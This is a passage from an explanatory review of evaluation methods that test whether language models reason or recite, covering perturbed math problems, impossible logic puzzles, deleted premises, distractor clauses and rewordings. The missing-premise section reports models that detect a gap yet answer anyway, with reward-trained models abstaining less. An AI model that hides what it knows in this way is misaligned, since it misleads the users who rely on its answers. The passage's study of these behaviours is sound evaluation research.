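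Es-sebbani and colleagues generated one family of impossible puzzles and several families of solvable ones, so they knew each puzzle's answer from how they built it. They tested seven open models with 14 to 120 billion parameters. Each setting had ten puzzles in six fixed wordings, about party guests, teams, doors and so on. A model had to say whether a solution existed and, if so, give one for a program to check.

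Asking for the solution revealed a bias that the yes-or-no scores had hidden. Llama 3.3 70B said that 88.3% of the impossible puzzles had a solution. A system that always says yes would score 100% on the solvable families, so Llama's high scores there are weak evidence of reasoning. In one solvable family with 200 rules, it correctly said that 98.3% of the puzzles had a solution but never produced a valid one. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a much stronger reasoner, scored 100% on the yes-or-no question for the same family with 100 rules but gave a valid solution only 53.3% of the time. Part of that gap may come from slips, since a single wrong value makes a solution invalid.

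The researchers then used four of the models to compare structural changes with changes in presentation.

| Change | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| **Structure, with the number of rules fixed** | |
| More guests free to choose, fewer tied to another guest's choice | Large drop |
| More even split between rules that favor coming and rules that favor staying home | Lower scores near an even split |
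| More guests whose choice the rules force | Drop of around 10% from none to all |
| Loop divided into more equal halves | Lower scores, but only at one puzzle size |
| **Presentation and added material** | |
| Rules in shuffled order | A change in every family, for the better in one |
| Filler rules about guests outside the main puzzle | Drop in the solvable families |
| A second copy of the puzzle with new names | About as hard as adding the same number of different rules |
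| Another of the six fixed wordings | Little change |
| Rules retold as detective, spy or heist stories | Drop of about 25 points |

A structural change may make a puzzle need more work, so a lower score doesn't necessarily show poor reasoning. Shuffling is more informative because the rules and the solution are the same in any order, so a model with a reliable procedure should do equally well. The models did not, and they also rarely detected that the second half of a doubled puzzle repeated the first. Scores on the stories are harder to interpret because a model has to extract each rule from a paragraph before reasoning about it. A language model checked that each story kept its rule, and 95.4% passed on the first attempt.

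Filler makes a puzzle longer as well as more cluttered, so Es-sebbani and colleagues also compared puzzles with the same total number of rules. In the family with tied guests, a small core padded with filler could be easier than a larger core without filler, so length alone does not explain the scores there.

The loop result is weak evidence. When describing their design, the researchers expected loops with one long half and one short half to be harder, because the model would have to follow a long chain. Loops with equal halves turned out to be harder, which the paper explains by saying that a short half is easier to find. The researchers could therefore have explained either result, and the effect disappears when all puzzle sizes are combined.

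Stronger models may be much less sensitive to presentation than these four. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) distorted the text of mathematics problems in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while some open models fell to zero on certain distortions.

### Edits that rule out the original method

In mathematics, an edit of a few words can make the usual method fail. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems from American high schools, and wrote two variants of each. The original method still works on the simple variant but not on the hard one. Both variants have a new answer and stay close to the original wording. Twelve doctoral students wrote the variants, another annotator checked each answer, and the team reviewed every problem on which the answer from OpenAI's o1-mini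 differed from the annotators' answer.

For example, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The chance that the three are sitting together is 1/12. The hard variant puts the presenters in order and asks for the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then sit in the middle, which happens in a third of those cases, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

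These are the scores of five of the 18 models, in percent:

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

MetaMath-13B's results illustrate recall. It scored 32.3% on problems from MATH's training set and 5.2% on problems from the test set, and the simple edits lowered its training-set score to 7.3%. The simple edits made no difference to o1-mini's score, so it was not just recalling answers. Its score did drop on the hard variants, where it may have applied memorized methods that no longer worked.

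Huang and colleagues looked for direct evidence of this in the working of two models. They read 20 failures from each, all on problems where the model had solved an easier version, and attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorization. In one o1-mini case, the original problem asked for all values of *n* and the variant asked for the smallest. The model solved the equation correctly but listed two values, 10 and 13, and it made the same mistake in five of 20 attempts.

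The researchers also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model on the simple variants. Most models gained less than five points overall on the hard variants, because the example helped them on some problems and misled them on others. This is good evidence that a familiar solution can mislead a model, at least when the solution is in the prompt.

We can't tell from any of this how much of o1-mini's 16-point drop from the simple variants to the hard ones came from misapplied methods. Huang and colleagues told their annotators to write hard variants that needed "harder problem-solving skills". The annotators often raised the degree of a polynomial or made the numbers too large for trial and error. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that the hard edits make the problems more complex. A model with no memory of the originals would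 probably have lost points too.

Models have improved a great deal since then. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for a subset of MATH, no longer adds new models because the best ones had reached about 96%. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote competition problems to make them harder and tested 23 models, which lost 21.7% of their original scores on average. GPT-5 stayed at 100% on one set of problems and fell from 93.3% to 86.7% on another. That fall may amount to two problems, since the percentages match 28 and 26 correct answers out of 30. Because the rewriting was meant to add difficulty, even a larger fall would not have been evidence that models had memorized methods.

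### Changing a rule of the task

An older approach keeps the general procedure but changes a rule that people usually take for granted. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. The tasks included adding in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, running Python code in which lists start at position 1 instead of 0, and judging chess openings after knights and bishops had swapped places. A program can work out the new answers for such tasks. In base 8, for instance, 14 + 57 is 73, because 4 and 7 make eleven, which is one eight and three, so the 3 is written down and the 1 is carried.

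A model that can add in any base should do about equally well in all of them. GPT-4 and the other models of 2023 usually beat chance under the changed rules but did consistently worse than under the normal ones. Because a model might fail just by missing the instruction, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, a much easier question that also depends on the new rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. A model that passes the check and still fails at addition has understood the rule but cannot apply it reliably. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) also uses altered bases, and *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses altered mathematical rules to separate deduction from recitation.

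Analogies between strings of letters led to a longer dispute. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". After a team reported that GPT-3 could solve such problems, *Response* (2023) repeated the test with a shuffled alphabet that began x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n. In that alphabet, if "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", then "b f z t" should become "b f z n". Language models did much worse with shuffled alphabets, which should not have happened if GPT-3 reasoned by analogy.

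*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) offered another explanation. To find the next letter in a strange alphabet, a model has to locate the current letter in a list and count along, and language models were known to count badly. GPT-4 solved the problems about as well as people did when it could write and run code to do the counting, and did significantly worse when it couldn't.

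However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) asked GPT models for the letter before or after a given one in each made-up alphabet, and they were usually right. The models could therefore do the auxiliary step in isolation. But the step may still cause errors in a full problem, which may need several such steps in a row, because small error rates add up.

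The code experiment is the stronger evidence because it removed the suspected obstacle and the scores recovered. It shows that GPT-4 could recognize the analogy but, without code, could not reliably apply it in an unfamiliar alphabet. Which finding matters depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure recognizing analogies or solving problems with them.

### Separating lost shortcuts from added difficulty

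In FOLIO's changed answers, the hard mathematics variants and the shuffled alphabets, the structural change may have both removed a shortcut and made the problem harder. Either would lower the score, so we can't tell from the drop alone how much came from losing the shortcut.

One way to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty is to compare changes that should be equally hard for a reasoner. For this reason, Wu and colleagues tested addition in bases close to ten, including both common ones (8 and 16) and rare ones (9 and 11). Adding in base 9 takes no more work than adding in base 8, so a model that does worse in base 9 is probably relying on familiarity.

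Researchers can also edit in both directions, making some problems easier by, for example, removing a step or lowering the degree of a polynomial. A model that reasons should score higher on the easier problems, while one that sticks to the old method will score lower on them as well as on the harder ones. Thatikonda and colleagues swapped "less than" and "greater than" in both directions in Logical Deduction, but in FOLIO they changed "or" to "and" and never the reverse. This is another reason to give their Logical Deduction results more weight.

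A solver can sometimes measure how much work a variant needs. Thatikonda and colleagues compared the lengths of their solver's proofs before and after editing, but the length changed for only 15 problems, too few for a firm conclusion. Proof length is also an imperfect guide to how hard a problem is for a language model. Every puzzle in the 2-SAT study is easy for a conventional solver, but most of the models failed on those with 200 rules.

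Human scores provide a check that does not depend on any program. They showed that the lookalikes in *The Riddle Riddle* were not simply harder than the riddles, and *Response* used them to confirm that the letter problems still made sense in the new alphabet. However, most people would struggle with base 9 or a list of 200 party rules for reasons unrelated to a model's.

The most direct control would be a new problem that needs the same method as the variant but does not resemble the original. For the round table, that could be a question about beads on a ring with the same answer, 1/36. A model that fails both problems may have difficulty with the method itself. If it solves the bead problem but still answers 1/12 for the presenters, the likely cause is the variant's resemblance to the original.

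## Removing or adding information

When researchers remove a necessary fact, such as the baker's number of trays, the warning sign is a score that holds up, rather than one that falls as it would after a structural change. But a steady score doesn't always mean the model used recall or a shortcut, because a good reasoner can sometimes work out the missing fact from what remains.

### Answer options without a question

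In an extreme version of this test, researchers delete the question from multiple-choice items and leave only the answer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tried this on 12 models with 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks: ARC (grade-school science), MMLU (57 college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate questions in 285 fields). The prompt allowed "any strategy necessary". Every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, where most items have four options.

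Balepur and colleagues dispute the usual conclusion from such scores, which is that the options contain clues and that the benchmark or the model is at fault. They read 180 pieces of reasoning that three of the models wrote while answering ARC items from the options alone. Some of the reasoning was shallow, as when one model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, looked for what the options had in common or tried to guess the question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

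A model that works out the question and then answers it has used much of the ability that the item tests, and arguably more. But the gap between 83% and 9% does not show that the models worked in that order. A model that has already picked the right option can more easily write a question that fits it. A model that saw the item in training may also recall the question rather than infer it. Balepur and colleagues could not rule this out, although no guess repeated the original word for word. They also treat the written reasoning as "soft evidence", since it may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The reasoning did pass some checks; for example, GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from it more than 90% of the time.

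Changing a test question can sometimes confirm that a model is using a shortcut, without relying on the model's own explanation. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given the options without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, the only one that does not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, Gemini chose the bottle.

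Even if a model is confirmed to use a shortcut when the question is removed, it may not use that shortcut when the question is present. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored far higher with the question than without it, so they were not relying only on the options. On SuperGPQA, three models that answered without reasoning first (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R) scored about the same with and without the question, which is more worrying. The difference between their two scores grew when they were free to reason.

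*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned the argument about guessed questions into a rule for auditing benchmarks. An item has a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they guess does not match the real one. For example, if the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, a model that picks the can because it is the only drink has used a shortcut, but a model that correctly infers a question about recycling because the other three are hard to recycle has not. On TruthfulQA, models could answer 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% have shortcuts under this rule.

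The lower figure depends on treating every matching guess as an inference. The same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so models may have recalled many of the questions, and for a reasoning benchmark recall is no better than a shortcut. On the other hand, the shortcuts that the rule did flag seem to have helped very little once models could see the question. Across 12 benchmarks, ten models averaged 77% on the flagged items and 77% on the rest. (The flagged items may have been harder in other ways, which would hide a benefit.)

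### Deleting one example from a language puzzle

Deleting the whole question leaves a task so odd that a model may approach it differently from the original. A more precise test deletes only one fact. Majmudar and Filatova (2026) did this in *Load-Bearing Context* with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each puzzle gives an average of 16 examples from an unfamiliar language, with English translations, and asks the solver to translate something new. The examples contain everything a solver needs, so deleting one may make some of the questions unanswerable.

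To find out which ones, Majmudar and Filatova invented the Question Damage Score. Here is a puzzle in a made-up language:

> 1. *mika tolo*: The dog sleeps.
> 2. *peri tolo*: The cat sleeps.
> 3. *mika sanu*: The dog eats.
>
> (a) Translate *peri sanu* into English.
> (b) How do you say "the cat"?

*Mika* and *tolo* each occur in two examples, so deleting one example never removes either word completely. *Peri* occurs only in example 2 and *sanu* only in example 3. An example's Question Damage Score is the number of questions whose text or answer needs a word that appears only in that example.

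| Example deleted | Word lost | Questions damaged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 0 |
| 2 | *peri* | (a) and (b) | 2 |
| 3 | *sanu* | (a) | 1 |

Majmudar and Filatova made two versions of each puzzle. In one, they deleted the example with the highest score, which here is example 2. In the other, they deleted an example at random. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example had a score above zero.

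The made-up puzzle also shows how the score can be wrong. Removing example 2 should make question (b) unanswerable, but *peri* is still the only unexplained word in question (a), so a solver who needs a word for "the cat" can guess it.

Something similar happens in the Pali puzzle that Majmudar and Filatova use to introduce their method. They delete the only example with *hoti* ("is") and mark two questions as unanswerable without it. But one of these questions asks for a translation of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*, and the puzzle supplies the words for king, village and god. A solver can easily guess "The king is the god of the village" and so learn the meaning of *hoti* for the other question.

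Deleting an example can also leave parts of its words in other examples. The same Pali example is the only one with *samano*, "the philosopher", but a solver can rebuild the word from *samane*, "the philosophers", in another example and the *-o* ending of other subjects in the puzzle. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge this problem and call their score an approximation. But they argue in their appendix that if a word occurs only once, its parts do too, and *samano* is a counterexample.

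Three models received the puzzles, with instructions to use only the examples and to write "N/A" for any question that could not be answered from the examples. The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers, with abstentions counted as wrong.

| Model | Original | Random deletion | Targeted deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3 | 24.1 | 29.3 |
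| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0 | 69.7 | 66.2 |

Only Gemini's drop after the targeted deletions was statistically significant. The small changes in score are weak evidence against reasoning, because one deletion usually affects only a minority of a puzzle's questions and a model that reasons would still get the others right. The scores with no examples are stronger evidence. GPT-5.4 still got 17.3%, Claude 15.1% and Gemini 27.0%, so some of their correct answers came from guesses, knowledge of the language or memory of the published puzzles.

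The models rarely abstained. Out of 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on two, Gemini on six and Claude on 30. Excluding puzzles where the model had also abstained on the original leaves zero, two and 21. Claude's 21 were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so its abstentions did not track how badly the puzzle was damaged. However, Majmudar and Filatova count abstentions by puzzle, which may miss models that responded correctly. For most deletions, the right response is to write "N/A" for a question or two and answer the rest.

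### The 21 puzzles that Gemini should have failed

Majmudar and Filatova put more weight on a result from a different test, in which they showed each model the original puzzle with its answers, then the altered version, and asked whether the original answers were still valid. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. They argue that reasoning from the remaining examples does not explain this.

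The paper's own tables make the result look much weaker. In 14 of the 21 cases, the score stayed the same rather than rising. Five of these ties were at 38% or below, including one at zero. If Gemini was already getting the damaged questions wrong, the damage could not lower its score.

The other nine ties were at 86% or above, and four of them were at 100%. The perfect scores are the most informative, because Gemini must have correctly answered any question that the deletion damaged. But two of the four puzzles, Ilokano and Old English, are included only because of random deletions. Gemini kept a perfect score after a targeted deletion only on Welsh and Swedish, and it can translate both languages without any examples. These two results show that it didn't need the context, but not that it had memorized the puzzles.

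In the remaining seven cases, Gemini did better after losing information. On the Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90%. Losing information shouldn't help a reasoner, so these gains may be luck, especially since Gemini attempted each version only once. Its scores also dropped by as much as 40 points after deletions it had judged harmless. On the Swedish puzzle, it stayed at 100% after the supposedly fatal deletion and fell to 83% after a supposedly harmless one. Majmudar and Filatova call this brittleness, but we would also expect swings in both directions from ordinary variation between runs.

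A list of puzzles where the score stayed the same or rose also leaves out those where it fell. On the 34 targeted versions that Gemini labelled unsolvable, its score rose on seven, stayed the same on 11 and fell on 16. That fits a model that uses the examples most of the time, has already learned some of the languages and varies a little from run to run. Recall may also contribute, but this experiment cannot separate its effect from the others, as Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge.

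### Hiding the name of the language

Researchers can rule out that a model memorized the answers by testing it on unpublished puzzles. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which no model could have seen in training. The olympiad's jury gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 79.5, above the 70 that earned a gold medal.

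A model's training data may include information about a problem's language even if it doesn't include the problem itself. Sánchez and colleagues therefore removed each language's name and the background information about it, such as its family and where people speak it, and ran seven models three times each. No model's score changed significantly. The estimated changes ranged from a loss of 11.7 points for Qwen 3.7 Max to a gain of 7.4 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. With only five problems, though, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Claude Opus 4.8's score, for example, fell by three points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 15.2 to a gain of 10.

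When the researchers averaged scores across models, only the problem in Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, showed a clear drop. Its average score fell from 21.0 to 15.2, and six of the seven models did worse. The language's name was a clue, because *dnye* means "language" and one of the items to solve was *nkéli dnye*, "English language". Losing the name would also have hurt a solver who knew nothing about Yélî Dnye, so the drop doesn't show that the models knew the language. Background information can contain evidence needed to solve a problem, and researchers need to check for this before they remove it.

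Hiding a language's name also leaves its words visible. In a separate quiz with four options per question, nine models recognized words from the problem languages between 37.5% and 75% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Some of them could probably have identified a language without its name.

### Missing premises in mathematics

Mathematics problems make it easier to be sure that a deletion has removed something necessary. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) count a premise as missing only if the complete problem has exactly one valid answer and the problem without the premise does not. They took GSM8K problems with two or three numerical facts, deleted one fact at random from each, and had people discard any problem that was still solvable, which left 582. GPT-4o then judged whether each model's reply pointed out the gap and either declined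 to answer or asked for more information.

When a fact was missing, OpenAI's o1 abstained on 55.7% of the problems, GPT-4o on 46.9% and DeepSeek-R1 on 16.5%. On the intact problems, all three abstained 0.5% of the time or less. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote more when a fact was missing, averaging 3,246 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 1,226 on the intact problems. Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lack critical thinking.

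However, these figures are weak evidence about recall, because Fan and colleagues recorded only whether a model abstained, not what it answered when it didn't. A model that makes up a number of trays and calculates correctly from it is counted as failing to abstain, even though it has not recited an answer. To detect recall, researchers would have to count how often models give the original problem's answer.

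It also helps to divide the replies more finely. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, sort them into five categories and give each a score. Here are the five applied to the baker problem with the number of trays hidden:

| Reply | Category | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 15. | Silent hallucination | −1 |
| Assuming 4 trays, 15. | Explicit assumption | −0.3 |
| The problem doesn't give enough information. | Abstention | 0.3 |
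| Six times the number of trays, minus 9. | Conditional formulation | 0.6 |
| How many trays did the baker fill? | Active elicitation | 1 |

The scores reflect how useful each reply is to someone who wants help, but the replies would rank differently as evidence of reasoning. "Six times the number of trays, minus 9" shows that the model has worked out everything except the missing number, while a request for the number of trays shows only that it found the gap. If a model keeps assuming the exact number that the researchers deleted, as in "Assuming 4 trays", it has probably memorized the original problem, even though it states the assumption openly.

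Tong and colleagues also found that training a model to solve problems can make it worse at handling missing information. They trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on solvable problems, rewarding it for correct answers. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 75.2% to 93.4%, but its average score on 274 problems with missing premises fell from 22.8 to 8.7 on the scale above (multiplied by 100). In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) also found that training for reasoning reduced abstention, by an average of 24% across 20 datasets. A model rewarded only for giving answers may give one even when it detects that something is missing.

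Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of this in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, where they had a language model read the working of two reasoning models and record whether those models noticed the missing information.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the gap | 45.3% | 52.9% |
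| Abstained | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| Abstained when told to check for gaps first | 52.7% | 65.8% |

When these models identified a gap, they still answered more than half the time. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 paper, found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution without stating it. The instruction to check first made a large difference, but it slightly lowered accuracy on complete questions, from 91.8% to 89.1% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 94.0% for the Qwen model. A low abstention rate in a study without such an instruction may therefore reflect a model's habits more than its reasoning.

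A high abstention rate on altered questions can also mislead unless it is compared with the rate on the original questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models from this year on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science that allowed them to abstain. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of the questions even when the correct answer was among the options. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised its abstention rate by 11.1 percentage points, to about 74%. A researcher who had tested only the altered questions would have credited the model with noticing that the answer was gone. Across all eight models, the abstention rate rose by an average of 5.05 points, and the increase was statistically significant for only two of them.

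The Arctic questions test knowledge, and a model unsure of the facts cannot easily tell that the right answer is missing. Current models do much better when the text they are given should contain everything they need. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested models on questions about a passage that sometimes did not contain the answer. A Gemini model and a Claude model wrongly answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, while three open models without extra training answered 28.9% to 51.1%.

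### Adding a fact that should not matter

Adding an irrelevant fact to a question doesn't change the correct answer, so a drop in accuracy suggests a weakness in the model's reasoning. As with rewording, a steady score proves less, because a model that repeats the published answer would also keep its score.

The best-known experiment of this kind is GSM-NoOp, from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a paper mainly about changing the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. The experiment added clauses that seemed relevant but had no effect on the answer (a "no-op" is a computer instruction that does nothing). In the baker problem, such a clause might be "five of the rolls are smaller than usual". The answer is still 15, but a model that tries to use every number might subtract five and say 10. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought the models were matching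 patterns from their training data, where problems contained only the facts needed to solve them.

Researchers have found the same weakness in some later models. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added one irrelevant number to school problems in Bangla, and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 changed their reasoning to use it, often reaching a wrong answer. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) examined Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on simple arithmetic problems with added nonsense. A prompt that begins "You have a cat and a dog", for example, might go on to give a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams. The model's attention to the added text, a measure of how strongly that text influences the next word, was much higher when it got a problem wrong than when it got one right. This is a correlation, so the added text may have caused the errors, or the model may have searched the whole prompt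 more widely when it was already stuck.

None of these models is among the strongest today, so a figure like 65% does not indicate how much a current leading model would lose.

### When an extra clause is a fair hint

An added clause tests reasoning only if it really is irrelevant, and that depends on how a sensible reader would take it. People generally assume that a speaker mentions things for a reason. In a school problem the assumption is even stronger, since nearly every number in one is there to be used. Here are some sentences that a researcher might add to the baker problem, just before "How many are left?":

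| Added sentence | Reasonable answers |
|---|---|
| The bakery opened in 1987. | 15 |
| Five of the rolls are smaller than usual. | 15 |
| Five of the unsold rolls are burnt. | 15, or 10 if burnt rolls don't count |
| A customer has reserved five of the unsold rolls. | 15, or 10 if the baker wants to know what is left to sell |

A model that answers 10 to either of the last two questions has arguably understood the situation better than whoever wrote the answer key. In the question about small rolls, 15 is correct because they are still rolls, but a reader could wonder why anyone would mention their size unless it affected the count.

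Making a distracting fact fit the story better can make a test harder, but it also makes the fact look more like something the solver should use. *DAGGER* (2026) adds distracting facts to 1,250 Bangla problems and builds them around the people, objects and events already in the story, so that a model cannot discard them just because they look out of place. By contrast, no reasonable reader would take the probability that a cat weighs 325 grams as a hint about how many pets someone has. An error there is better evidence of a real weakness, but the sentence is so strange that the error is weaker evidence about ordinary use.

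A wrong answer alone does not show why a model went wrong. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, but the model answers 8 after a clause is added saying that seven of the rolls are small. The model clearly used the seven, but it may have done so blindly or because it took the clause as a hint to exclude the small rolls. Adding a sentence such as "Small rolls count too" helps separate these explanations. A model that was following a hint should now answer 15. If it still answers 8, the hint does not explain the error. Researchers can also give the altered problems to people. If many of them answer 8, the problem is ambiguous and the answer key needs changing.

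Mirzadeh and colleagues have some evidence against the hint explanation for GSM-NoOp. They put worked examples in the prompt, either several of the same question or problems with similar irrelevant facts. A reader who had only misunderstood the convention should have learned from these to ignore the extra clause, but the models continued to struggle. Most of the drop is therefore unlikely to come from assuming that the question-writer included the clause for a reason, at least in the models of 2024. This does not show that every added clause was irrelevant.

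In formal logic, researchers can prove that a rule is irrelevant, but the proof may not cover every case they want it to. In the party puzzles of Es-sebbani and colleagues, a solver can ignore the filler rules if the core rules contradict each other, because no filler can make such a puzzle solvable. If the puzzle has a solution, the guest list must also satisfy the filler rules. The filler lowered scores in these solvable puzzles, where even a perfect reasoner would have to read it.

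## Changing the wording, order or format

The baker has 15 rolls left whether the question asks how many are "left" or how many "remain", and whether the reply is a sentence or JSON. If researchers change only the wording, order or format of a question, a model that reasons should stay as accurate as before. If accuracy falls, the model may have been relying on the form of the question. But many of these changes also alter the meaning slightly or give the model extra work, which may lower even a good reasoner's score.

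### Early findings

In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed that changing capitalization, spacing or the characters around option labels could shift scores considerably on multiple-choice and classification tasks, in large models as well as small ones. In 2024, Xinyun Chen and colleagues found that the order of the premises affected how well models solved logic problems. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), Kostić, Fallon and colleagues cite both findings among the reasons to doubt small differences between benchmark scores. When Es-sebbani and colleagues tested open models with shuffled party rules this year, order still affected the results.

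A family problem from the same period became better known than either. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked, "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself.

| Version | Alice has | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 |
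| 2 | 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 |

The four versions have different correct answers but use the same method and are equally difficult, so a reasoner should do equally well on all of them. GPT-4 answered each version 60 times. It almost always failed version 3 and almost always solved version 4, whether the prompt told it to think carefully or to give only the number.

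Versions 3 and 4 have the same numbers in the same places, with only the words "brother" and "sister" swapped, although Nezhurina and colleagues describe the versions as differing only in their numbers. No obvious shortcut explains the two results. Adding the numbers gives 5 both times, which is correct for version 3, the one GPT-4 failed. Forgetting to count Alice gives 4 for version 3 and 1 for version 4, and both are wrong.

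The researchers also asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total. This question needs the same addition as the original and has the same answer. The models solved it reliably in every version, so they could count Alice among the girls, but they often failed to infer that all the girls are her brother's sisters. Nezhurina and colleagues do not conclude that the models were unable to reason. When a large model got the answer right, its written working was usually right too.

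The journal version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), covers reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They got more answers right on average, but their accuracy still varied strongly between versions of the problem. Because the problem was famous by then, the researchers suspected that it had entered training data. They found signs of this in Claude 3.5 Sonnet by comparing problem versions from before and after its release. They also showed that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from solving none of the problems of this type to solving most after training on such problems. A current model's success on the original problem would therefore be weak evidence that it can reason.

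### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models on three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions, SQuAD has questions whose answers appear in a Wikipedia passage, and AMEGA has open-ended questions about medical cases. The language model Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each benchmark twice, once replacing words with synonyms and once keeping the words but changing the sentence structure, for example by turning "Maslow proposed the idea" into "the idea was proposed by Maslow".

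| Benchmark | Measure | Average loss with synonyms | Average loss with rearranged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Accuracy, in percent | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD | Word overlap with the correct answer (F1), in percent | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA | Score out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

The paper concludes that models depend more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of grammar, but its own example of a synonym change casts doubt on this. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The rewritten version changes this option to "Ladder of necessities" and another theory, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". The original tests whether a student knows the name of Maslow's theory, but the rewrite removes that name, so a student who knows it has to guess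 what the option means.

Judging by the scores, this may have happened often. If the rewriting had turned a fixed share of the questions into guesswork, every model would have lost about that share of its score above the 25% expected from chance. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 86.1% on MMLU, which is 61.1 points above chance, and lost 9.7 points, or 16% of that margin. Llama 3.1 8B lost 21% of its margin, and Gemma 3 1B, a very small model from Google, lost 20%. These similar losses are consistent with damaged questions, but they could also have occurred because all the models relied on familiar words.

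The same calculation also weakens the paper's finding that larger models are less robust on MMLU. Larger models lost more points, but the smallest ones scored close to chance and had few points to lose.

On SQuAD, where the rewriting had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, replacing words with synonyms lowered scores only slightly more than rearranging sentences did. Faghih and colleagues checked that their rewordings kept the meaning, and average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points. The 7.72-point loss on MMLU therefore probably overstates the effect of wording alone. Researchers could test this by giving both versions to people who know the subject, or by replacing only ordinary words and keeping the technical terms.

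Kostić and colleagues also compared the models' rankings before and after rewriting, using Kendall's tau. This is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. On MMLU, tau was 0.98 with synonyms and 0.99 with rearranged sentences. MMLU had the largest loss in accuracy but the most stable ranking, because most models lost similar amounts.

The rankings on SQuAD and AMEGA changed more, with tau values between 0.87 and 0.93. The 23 models form 253 pairs, and a tau of 0.87 means that about 16 pairs swapped order. The paper calls such leaderboards brittle. But five of the models had original F1 scores between 88.9% and 89.7% on SQuAD, and models that close could easily change places by chance in a test of only 1,000 questions.

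### Scrambled text

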